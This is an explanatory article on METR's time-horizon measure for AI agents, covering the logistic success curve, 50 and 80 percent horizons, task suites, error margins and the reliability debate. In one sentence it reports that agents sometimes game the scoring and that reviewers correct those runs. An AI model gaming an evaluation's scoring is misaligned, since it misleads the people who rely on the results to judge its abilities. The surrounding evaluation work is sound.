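# AI agent time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success

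## What does it mean for an AI agent to have a time horizon at a given success rate?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software (a "scaffold") that gives it tools and returns the results. Its time horizon at a given success rate is the length of the tasks it completes at that rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80 percent horizon is shorter, because agents fail more often as tasks get longer.

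The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the leading AI companies' models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 and has about 30 staff. Private philanthropies pay for most of its work. The big AI companies give it computing credits but no money.

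*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because ordinary benchmarks lack a common unit. A benchmark score is the percentage of a particular set of problems that a model solves, and once models solve nearly all of them, the scores no longer show which model is better. Comparing models released several years apart is harder still, because a test that suits one is too hard or too easy for the other. The time horizon puts them on one scale by measuring tasks by how long they take people to complete. The paper puts the 50 percent horizon at 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

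### From tasks to a curve

The original paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom code for a graphics processor, with the goal of making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

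A task in this sense is a unit of work that can't easily be divided among several people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its current figures, gives the example of solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row. METR counts that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could work on the problems in parallel.

To assign each task a human time, METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's human time is two hours. When it has no usable attempt, METR estimates the time, as it did for 21 tasks in the original paper.

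The people timed on these tasks are new to the work, which affects what "a two-hour task" means. In a side experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a freelancer or a new hire two hours. At those ratios, it might take somebody who already knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

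The agent tries every task several times. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR's tracker page now lists six runs. Each run is scored as a pass or a fail. Many tasks are pass/fail by nature, and for those with graded scores, METR sets a passing threshold at roughly human level. For the eight-hour research tasks, that threshold is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring and correct those results.

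At this point METR has, for each agent, a scatter of points, one per task, with human time along the bottom and success rate up the side. It draws a smooth falling curve through them. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so that equal ratios take up equal space: from one hour to two is the same step as from eight hours to sixteen. The curve itself is a logistic curve, the S-shape that statisticians commonly use for yes/no outcomes:

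p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task of that length, and h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope, β (beta), sets how fast success falls as human time grows. Success drops sharply near h if β is large and declines gradually over a wide range of task lengths if β is small. When t equals h, t/h is 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so p is one half for any β.

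Kwa and colleagues write the curve as σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With natural logarithms, e^(−β(log h − log t)) equals (t/h)^β, so the curve can also be written as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). It is often easiest to use the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which are (h/t)^β.

METR explained how it estimates h and β in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices. For each agent separately, it finds the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a large family would dominate the fit if every task counted equally. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

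METR can read a time horizon off the fitted curve at any success rate. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the human time at which it crosses 80 percent. Kwa and colleagues used the 50 percent horizon as their headline figure and computed the 80 percent horizon to check that the growth trend did not depend on that choice. Both horizons come from the same runs, with no separate test for 80 percent reliability.

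### An invented agent

For an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1, the odds of success on a task are 4 hours divided by the time the task takes a human, so doubling that time halves the odds.

| Human time of the task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
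| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50 percent horizon of four hours and an 80 percent horizon of one hour. The ratio between them, four, depends only on β. The agent completes one in five of the tasks that take a person 16 hours (two working days), and it fails about one in seventeen 15-minute tasks. If the curve were steeper, with β = 2 and the same h, the agent would succeed at 94 percent of one-hour tasks and 6 percent of 16-hour tasks, but its 50 percent horizon would still be four hours.

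Real agents follow the curve only roughly. Kwa and colleagues call the fit "fairly good" but note a jump in success rates between tasks of under a minute and longer ones. The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by fitting a line of difficulty against log human time that could bend. The line was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a factor of ten. A small gain in ability can move an agent's horizon a long way if the horizon is in the flat stretch.

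### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which is a measure of their difficulty. It doesn't mean that the agent can work on its own for two hours, as readers often assume. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they can write code in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and because they need to look up less. It doesn't publish exact running times, since these vary a lot with the company that serves the model and with the set-up. Confusing running time with the horizon can also overstate an agent's ability, because an agent that works all night on a job a person finishes in ten minutes has only completed a ten-minute task.

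An agent can succeed at tasks much longer than its time horizon, so the horizon is not the longest task it can do. o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes, meaning the fitted curve predicts that it fails half of the tasks of that length, but it succeeded at several that take more than four hours. The research organisation Epoch AI republishes the figures on a page called *METR Time Horizons*. The page's description wrongly begins by tying the horizon to the longest task a model can complete, though it later gives METR's own procedure correctly.

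"80 percent at one hour" is an average over tasks of about that length, and the agent's chance of success on any particular task may be higher or lower. Suppose there are ten one-hour tasks. One agent solves eight of them on every attempt and never solves the other two. A second agent solves each of the ten on four attempts out of five. Both have a success rate of 80 percent, so the success curve doesn't show the difference between them, but that difference matters a good deal to someone with one particular task to delegate.

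What METR observes lies between these extremes. Its example is a GPT-5 agent with a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the remainder. If the mixed third comes out at about even, the average is 50 percent, as the curve requires. So for roughly two tasks in three near its horizon, the choice of task all but settled the outcome and chance in the individual run had little to do with it. ("Every time" means in each of METR's handful of runs; a task with six passes out of six could still fail on the seventh.)

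All of this holds for the kind of task METR uses, which is self-contained, clearly specified, mostly about software, and checkable by a program. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for "messiness", which includes factors such as novelty and an environment that changes during the work. They found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on others that take humans the same time. METR has found similar growth in other fields but quite different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon on these suites therefore doesn't mean that an agent will succeed at two hours of a lawyer's work, or even of a programmer's ordinary work.

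### Two task suites and a ceiling

TH1.0 consists of the 170 tasks in the original paper and the data from them. METR (2026) released its successor, TH1.1, in January, removing 15 of those tasks and adding 73 new ones for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

At the same time, METR moved its runs from its in-house software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move had little effect on the measured horizons, but the new tasks had a larger one. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models had not changed, so a horizon always depends on the task suite used to measure it, and a fair comparison between two agents requires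 figures from the same suite.

The figures also carry wide margins. To estimate them METR draws random samples from its own data, first of task families, then of tasks, then of runs, and refits the curve each time to see how much the answer moves. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, TH1.1 gave 320 minutes with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729. (These are January's numbers; a correction to the fitting in March lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to a fifth.)

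The margins of error grow as agents improve. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't in order to bracket its ability. TH1.1 has no task above 30 hours and few that the newest models fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. A handful of tasks can change such an estimate considerably. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the estimate dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because these included a few machine learning problems on which the model had done very well.

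On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, then TH1.1. The notice was still up in September. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

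The 16-hour limit therefore applies to figures from TH1.1, where it mostly affects the 50 percent horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon on that suite was somewhat over an hour, and METR has plenty of tasks of that length. But the shortage of long tasks also affects the 80 percent estimate, which comes from a curve whose slope depends partly on those tasks.

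## Why did evaluators choose 50 percent, and why do they also report 80?

METR can compute a horizon at any success rate from an agent's fitted curve, so it had to choose which one to publish. In its March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 50 percent, the term in brackets equals 1, so the horizon is h. The term falls to 1/4 at 80 percent and 1/19 at 95 percent, and β determines how much shorter the horizon gets.

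The 50 percent convention comes from item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for analysing tests that Kwa and colleagues adapted for their curve. It is used to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty, on one scale, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its standard form, a person's ability equals a question's difficulty when they have a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. METR kept this convention but fixed each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time it takes humans. An agent's ability can therefore be expressed in minutes or hours, and doesn't depend on how other agents did. The Lexile Framework for reading, which Fithian mentions, was an earlier attempt to tie ability to an outside scale.

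Toxicologists have long used a midpoint too. They measure how poisonous a substance is by its median lethal dose, which kills half the animals in a test, though they don't treat that dose as safe. Because animals vary in tolerance, the share that die rises along an S-shaped curve as the dose increases. Finding the midpoint of that curve takes far fewer animals than finding the dose that kills one in a hundred.

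### Why the middle of the curve is easier to measure

A run is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. If an agent nearly always passes a task, one more pass hardly changes the estimate of its ability. For a given slope, the information a run provides about the position of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing. This product is 0.25 at 50 percent, 0.16 at 80 percent and just under 0.05 at 95 percent, so about five runs on tasks the agent passes 95 percent of the time provide as much information as one run on a task it passes half the time.

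The slope is a second source of error. In logarithms, the horizon at success rate p is

log t_p = log h − logit(p)/β

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50 percent, 1.39 at 80 percent and 2.94 at 95 percent. A mistake in β therefore has no direct effect on the 50 percent horizon, and a growing effect as the threshold moves away from 50 in either direction.

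Take the invented agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours, and suppose the data only narrow its slope to somewhere between 0.8 and 1.25:

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.8 | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.6 hours | 16 hours | 12.1 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 42 minutes | 60 minutes | 79 minutes |
| 95% | 6 minutes | 13 minutes | 23 minutes |

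The highest estimate is 1.9 times the lowest at 80 percent and 3.8 times the lowest at 95 percent. In practice h is also uncertain, which adds error to every row.

The midpoint may also depend less on the kind of curve METR fits. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* argued that an agent goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing over some range of task lengths, and that many methods would put the 50 percent point in the middle of that range. This is only roughly true, because most of the other reasonable models METR tried in March lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent agents, and many raised the 80 percent ones.

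The 50 percent point loses some of this advantage with the newest agents, which pass most of TH1.1. METR has to extend their curves beyond most of its data to find h, so an error in the slope also shifts h, and the best-measured point on the curve can move above 50 percent. Even the original suite had few tasks of the right length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 that take people between one and four hours, where the leading agents' horizons fell in 2025.

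### What flawed tasks do to a high threshold

Some tasks are impossible to pass, for example because a file is missing or the scoring program rejects correct answers. If 5 percent of tasks at every length are like this, an agent's observed success rate is 95 percent of its success rate on the working tasks. The agent must then pass about 53 percent of the working tasks to score 50 percent overall, about 84 percent to score 80 percent, and all of them to score 95 percent.

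For the invented agent, with h = 4 hours and β = 1 on sound tasks, the horizons change as follows:

| Success rate | Horizon on sound tasks | Horizon with 5% of tasks flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 95% | 13 minutes | none |

The flawed tasks reduce the 50 percent horizon by a tenth, the 80 percent horizon by a quarter and the 90 percent horizon by half. The 95 percent horizon no longer exists, because the agent doesn't reach a 95 percent success rate even on the shortest tasks. METR's formula would still produce a number, since a logistic curve always approaches 100 percent for short enough tasks, but that number would reflect the assumed shape of the curve more than the agent's performance.

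Misjudging how long a task takes a human can do similar damage. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on issues from METR's own code, one issue required adding simple comments to ten Python files. The code's maintainers took less than five minutes, an outside contractor took about an hour and a half, and the agents failed in all 30 runs. If METR had listed it as a five-minute task, those failures would have counted heavily against an agent's reliability on short work, but they are much less surprising for a task that takes an hour and a half.

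Very low thresholds are also a problem because agents can meet them on some tasks by guessing. Some of the shortest tasks in the original suite are multiple choice, and random guessing gets a quarter of them right. Kwa and colleagues found that this mattered only for the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

A horizon can also fall to zero when the tasks are sound but the standard is too strict for the models. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study based on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, counted an attempt as a success if it scored 8 or more. Its 80 percent horizon starts at zero because at first the fitted model didn't predict that the leading AI models would reach 80 percent. With a pass mark of 9, even the 50 percent horizon starts at zero. So 50 percent is a safe threshold only if current models often meet the standard for success.

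Kwa and colleagues concluded that they couldn't confidently measure horizons at success rates such as 95 percent with the tasks they had. Similarly, METR explains on its tracker page that it doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Who reports 80 percent

METR has reported 80 percent horizons since its original paper, which found that they were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons but grew at about the same rate. In a January 2026 METR note on the limitations of time horizons, one of the paper's main authors described the 80 percent figure as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

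This check is weaker than a separate measurement would be, because METR computes both horizons from the same h and β. If every agent had the same slope, the 80 percent horizon would be the 50 percent horizon divided by a constant, and both would grow at the same rate, so the check is informative only to the extent that slopes differ between agents. The January note also describes an odd effect of using only two parameters. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, which it used to pass a fifth of the time, the extra successes can flatten its whole curve and lower its 80 percent horizon, even if it has got no worse at short tasks. The note recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

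In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses 80 percent as its main threshold. The tasks involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of how long the rest would take. Each run is limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI doesn't explain why it chose 80 percent, and it had earlier estimated the growth of time horizons at both 50 and 80 percent.

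Forecasters have also used the 80 percent threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of AI experts, people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") and members of the public. Respondents estimated when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's 2037. All three groups' median forecasts for the longest 80 percent horizon by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, published before the survey closed, was already 3 hours and 6 minutes.

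The institute gives no reason for choosing 80 percent either, but the choice kept its questions within the range that METR could still measure.

*BRIDGE* (2026) uses AI models' performance to estimate how long tasks take people. Its main analysis is at 50 percent success, and it also reports 80 percent because many practical uses demand more reliability. The best models it covers have a horizon of about two hours at 50 percent and about 40 minutes at 80 percent.

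An 80 percent threshold is noticeably stricter than 50 percent, and on the logit scale it is less than half as far from 50 percent as 95 percent is. There is no statistical reason to choose it over 75 or 85 percent.

### The objection that 50 percent ignores reliability

Claude Mythos Preview's result in May 2026 set off alarmed posts on social media. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that 50 percent is an "arbitrary" level and a low bar. He argued that generative AI's main weakness is its unreliability, and that a graph with a threshold of only 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance". He added that METR's tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80 or 95 percent, and that without data at 95 or 99 percent, nobody knows whether growth will continue at those levels.

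METR had already conceded much of this. In its January note, it states that a 50 percent horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to an AI, and that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98 percent or more. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the measure, had likewise said that the best models of the time could do some tasks that take experts hours but were reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes.

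METR argues on its tracker page that horizons at success rates above 80 percent should follow a similar trend to those at 50 and 80 percent, because those two trends are very similar. This is an extrapolation, and Marcus is right that no measurements confirm it. The similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve.

He is partly right about room to measure, since an 80 percent horizon of about three hours is well short of METR's longest tasks. But a stricter threshold helps only while agents still fail some of the tasks. Mythos Preview passed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit, so AISI can't tell how quickly the model's success rate would fall on longer ones. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons.

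Raising the threshold doesn't make the tasks more realistic, either. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* warns that, for this reason, readers can overinterpret even the 80 percent figures.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number for two purposes. Fifty percent is a sensible choice for tracking a trend, because METR needs a threshold it can measure with little error in models released years apart, and the exact level matters less. If horizons double every seven months and the 80 percent horizon stays five times shorter than the 50 percent one, the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length about 16 months later. The January note accordingly treats the growth rate as more important than any single model's horizon.

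Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular job needs a threshold that reflects how bad a failure would be. At a threshold of 50 percent, the rule Fithian uses to score horizon estimates penalises two mistakes equally: counting a task as within the agent's reach when the agent fails, and ruling out a task when the agent succeeds. At 80 percent the penalty for the first mistake is four times as large as for the second, and at 95 percent it would be 19 times as large. An 80 percent horizon therefore suits someone for whom a failed attempt is about four times as bad as a missed success, but it isn't a general guarantee of reliability. For someone assessing dangers, a lower threshold may be enough. Kwa and colleagues couldn't rule out that an AI able to do month-long tasks only half the time would transform society, or be capable of catastrophic harm.

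## Why is the 80 percent horizon several times shorter?

Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent quadruples the odds of success an agent must reach, from 1:1 to 4:1. Out of 100 runs, successes rise from 50 to 80, a factor of 1.6, and failures fall from 50 to 20, a factor of 2.5, which multiply to 4.

On METR's curve the odds of success at a task of human time t are (h/t)^β. The 80 percent horizon, t80, is the human time at which those odds equal 4:

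(h/t80)^β = 4

Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives

h/t80 = 4^(1/β)

The left-hand side is the horizon ratio. METR gives the equation in the rearranged form t80 = h × (1/4)^(1/β). The ratio depends only on β, so an agent with a 50 percent horizon of four minutes has the same ratio as one with a horizon of four hours if their curves are equally steep. The same steps work for any other success rate. At 90 percent the odds are 9 to 1, so the 90 percent horizon is 9^(1/β) times shorter than the 50 percent one.

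| Slope β | Odds of failure when human time doubles | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 90% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 times higher | 10.1 | 39 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times higher | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| 1.0 | 2 times higher | 4 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times higher | 2.5 | 4.3 |

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon if and only if the slope, β, is 1 or less. In Zhao's fits to METR's data, 19 of 20 models on TH1.1 have slopes of 1 or less. On TH1.0, the slopes for o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11) are slightly steeper, so their 50 percent horizons are about 3.7 and 3.5 times their 80 percent horizons.

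### How a shallow curve stretches the gap

Each equal step to the left on the curve's logarithmic axis divides the human time by the same factor. Going from 50 to 80 percent success requires a fourfold rise in the odds of success, and the curve's slope determines how many steps that takes.

With β = 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success, so two halvings raise the odds from even (50 percent) to 4 to 1 (80 percent), and the ratio between the two horizons is 4. With β = 0.6, each halving multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, so reaching 4 to 1 takes 3.3 halvings, which shorten the task tenfold. In general, the number of halvings is 2/β. An agent with half the slope of another needs twice as many halvings, which squares the ratio, from 4 at β = 1 to 16 at β = 0.5.

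An agent with a shallow logistic curve succeeds at a fair share of long tasks but still fails occasionally at quite short ones, so its success rate rises slowly as tasks get shorter. The gap between the two horizons would be smaller if success fell in a straight line as task length increased. For example, if an agent's success rate dropped steadily from 100 percent on the very shortest tasks to 50 percent on four-hour tasks, it would pass 80 percent at 96 minutes, making the 50 percent horizon 2.5 times as long as the 80 percent horizon.

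A shallower curve can also give an agent a shorter 80 percent horizon than another agent even when its 50 percent horizon is longer. The invented agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has an 80 percent horizon of one hour. A second invented agent has twice the 50 percent horizon, 8 hours, but a slope of 0.6, so its 80 percent horizon is only 48 minutes. Their curves cross at about 85 minutes, where both agents succeed 74 percent of the time. The second agent is the better choice only for tasks longer than that, so neither horizon alone is enough to choose between them.

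Some tests produce curves so shallow that the ratio isn't useful. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a post from July 2025, applied the method to other benchmarks, including Video-MME, a test of questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent correctly for videos under two minutes long and 67.4 percent for videos 30 to 60 minutes long. By METR's extrapolation, the score would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. The 80 percent point must be around two minutes, so the ratio would be 500 or more. These figures are video lengths, not human times, and METR concluded that length was too weakly related to difficulty for a horizon to mean much.

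### Two units for the slope

The same post gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's original suite, which corresponds to a ratio of 10 in the table above. But Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons on that suite. By the formula, those ratios correspond to slopes between about 0.77 and 1.

The discrepancy comes from the base of the logarithm. METR's formulas write "log" without a base, which makes no difference to h but does change β. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian write METR's regression with the base-2 logarithm, which goes up by 1 each time human time doubles. The natural logarithm goes up by only 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The same drop in the log odds is therefore spread over fewer units, and the slope per unit is larger. To convert a slope per doubling into the natural-log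 units of the formula, as Zhao does, one divides by 0.693:

0.6 / 0.693 ≈ 0.87

and 4^(1/0.87) is about 5, in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

In the July post, a slope of 0.25 means that the odds of failure are multiplied by 1.28 when a task's length doubles. That figure is e^0.25, which confirms that the post's slopes are per doubling. If they were in natural-log units, the odds would be multiplied by 2^0.25, or 1.19. METR used 0.25 as a cut-off. If more than half of the models on a benchmark had a shallower slope, METR judged the link between human time and success too weak for a meaningful time horizon and left the benchmark out of its main analysis. At a slope of 0.25, the 50 percent horizon is about 47 times as long as the 80 percent horizon.

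The formula in METR's March 2026 note, h × (1/4)^(1/β), works only with the natural-log slope. The July post's slope of 0.6 is per doubling, so using it as β makes the 80 percent horizon half as long as it should be. For a slope b per doubling, the 50 percent horizon is 4^(0.693/b) times the 80 percent horizon.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

After correcting its fitting in March, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80 percent horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, calculated from a table in the same note that shows how the horizons change after adjusting for errors in the human times. The adjustment raised the 80 percent horizon by 9 percent, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

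This is an inference from rounded numbers, but the method can be checked on the 50 percent horizon. The table gives an adjusted value of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36 percent below the unadjusted value. Undoing that decrease gives 11 hours 56 minutes, within three minutes of METR's figure.

The horizon ratio is 719 minutes divided by 70, or a little over 10. Solving 4^(1/β) = 10.3 gives a slope of about 0.59 in natural-log units. METR's average slope of 0.6 is per doubling, which equals 0.87 in natural-log units, so Opus 4.6 has a much shallower curve than the average model on the original suite. With the average slope and the same 50 percent horizon, its 80 percent horizon would have been about 2 hours 25 minutes.

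Halving the task length repeatedly, starting from 12 hours, gives these values on the fitted curve:

| Human time | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 6 hours | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 hours | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 45 minutes | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| 22 minutes | 7.8 to 1 | 89% |

The first halving of task length removes six hours of work and adds ten percentage points to the success rate. Each later halving multiplies the odds of success by the same factor but adds fewer points, because the probability is closer to its limit of 100 percent. The curve reaches 90 percent at about 18 minutes, a fortieth of the 50 percent horizon.

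For a curve this shallow, a small error in the slope changes the ratio a lot. A slope of 0.5 instead of 0.6 would raise the ratio from 10 to 16, and a slope of 0.7 would lower it to about 7. Around a slope of 1.5, the same change of 0.1 would only move the ratio to 2.4 or 2.7. The 50 percent horizon is also very uncertain for this model, and other reasonable curves give a smaller gap, so the ratio of about 10 is more a result of METR's standard fit than a settled property of Opus 4.6.

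### What the formula assumes

The exact ratio of 4^(1/β) requires a logistic curve, with a single slope from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of many hours.

Such a curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis. If an agent reaches 80 percent at a tenth of its 50 percent horizon, the curve must fall to 20 percent at ten times that horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be about 120 hours, or three working weeks. METR has no tasks above 30 hours, and at that length the fitted curve still predicts success more than a third of the time. So METR's tasks can't be used to check whether the lower part of the curve has the shape the formula gives it.

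Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, which is evidence against a single slope. If an agent's 50 percent point is just above that range, tasks may not get noticeably easier until they are close to 2 minutes long. If the range were completely flat, an agent with its 50 percent point above it and its 80 percent point below it would have a 50 percent point more than 15 times its 80 percent point, whatever its slope elsewhere. Another agent that responded to difficulty in the same way, but had both points above 30 minutes, could have a much smaller ratio. When the slope varies, the gap depends on where the agent's two points fall as well as on β.

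An 80 percent horizon also doesn't require a logistic curve. *BRIDGE* reads it from success rates smoothed over 15 tasks at a time. Its horizons are 40 minutes at 80 percent and roughly two hours at 50 percent, a ratio of about 3. A logistic curve would need a slope of about 1.26 to produce that ratio. The ratio may differ from METR's partly because *BRIDGE* estimates human times from models' performance. Those estimates are likely to follow difficulty for AIs more closely than measured times do, which would make success fall more steeply as task length increases.

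For some benchmarks, the ratio is entirely an assumption. Where a benchmark had published only an overall score for each model, METR couldn't estimate both h and the slope β, so it set β to 0.6 per doubling, the average for its own suite. An 80 percent horizon calculated for such a benchmark would always be a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, even if models were no more reliable on its shorter tasks than on its longer ones.

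On its own suite, METR fits the slope to the results from all the tasks together. A few failures on tasks of a few seconds can therefore lower Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes, even if the agent's results on 70-minute tasks stay the same.

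## Does the slope of the curve measure how consistent an agent is?

A shallow success curve doesn't by itself show that an agent is inconsistent, in the sense that repeated runs of the same task turn out differently. An agent with a shallow curve sometimes manages a day's work and sometimes fails at a five-minute job, whereas one with a steep curve completes nearly everything up to a certain length and nearly nothing beyond it. Kwa and colleagues come close to treating a shallow curve as a sign of inconsistency. They infer from 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones that models which sometimes succeed at difficult tasks "cannot reliably perform tasks of moderate length". That is a fair statement about reliability, since an agent does have a sizeable chance of failing a moderately long task picked at random.

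### Two agents with one curve

The two agents in the earlier example both succeed 80 percent of the time. If each attempts ten four-hour tasks, with ten runs per task, agent A always solves the same eight tasks, so it is perfectly consistent. Agent B solves each of the ten tasks in eight runs, which is as inconsistent as an agent with that success rate can be.

METR's method gives them the same curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the March note on modelling choices, the fit picks the h and β that maximise a weighted sum with one term for each task:

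S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)

Here S is the share of runs that the agent passed, and p is the curve's predicted probability of success for a task of that length. All ten tasks have the same human time, so they all have the same p. If they also have equal weights, A's eight solved tasks contribute log p each and its two failures contribute log(1 − p) each, for a total of 8 log p + 2 log(1 − p). Each of B's ten tasks contributes 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p), so B's total is the same. At any given length, the curve depends only on the average of S over tasks.

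When METR resamples its tasks and runs, A gets a wider margin of error than B, even though A is perfectly consistent. If ten tasks are drawn at random from A's record, with repeats allowed, the success rate is typically about 13 percentage points away from 80 percent. B's tasks are all alike, so only chance differences between runs affect its success rate, which typically moves by about 4 points.

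The two agents' success rates can also match at every other task length. A task's "equivalent time" is the human time of an average task that is just as hard for an AI. Suppose A solves every task with an equivalent time under 16 hours and none above it. If human time tracked difficulty perfectly, A's curve would drop straight from 100 percent to zero at 16 hours. But if the equivalent times are spread around the human times in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of 5.4, A's curve falls gradually. Its slope is about 1, its 50 percent horizon is 16 hours and its 80 percent horizon is about four hours. B could have nearly the same curve on tasks with no such spread, purely through chance in its runs.

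### What flattens a curve

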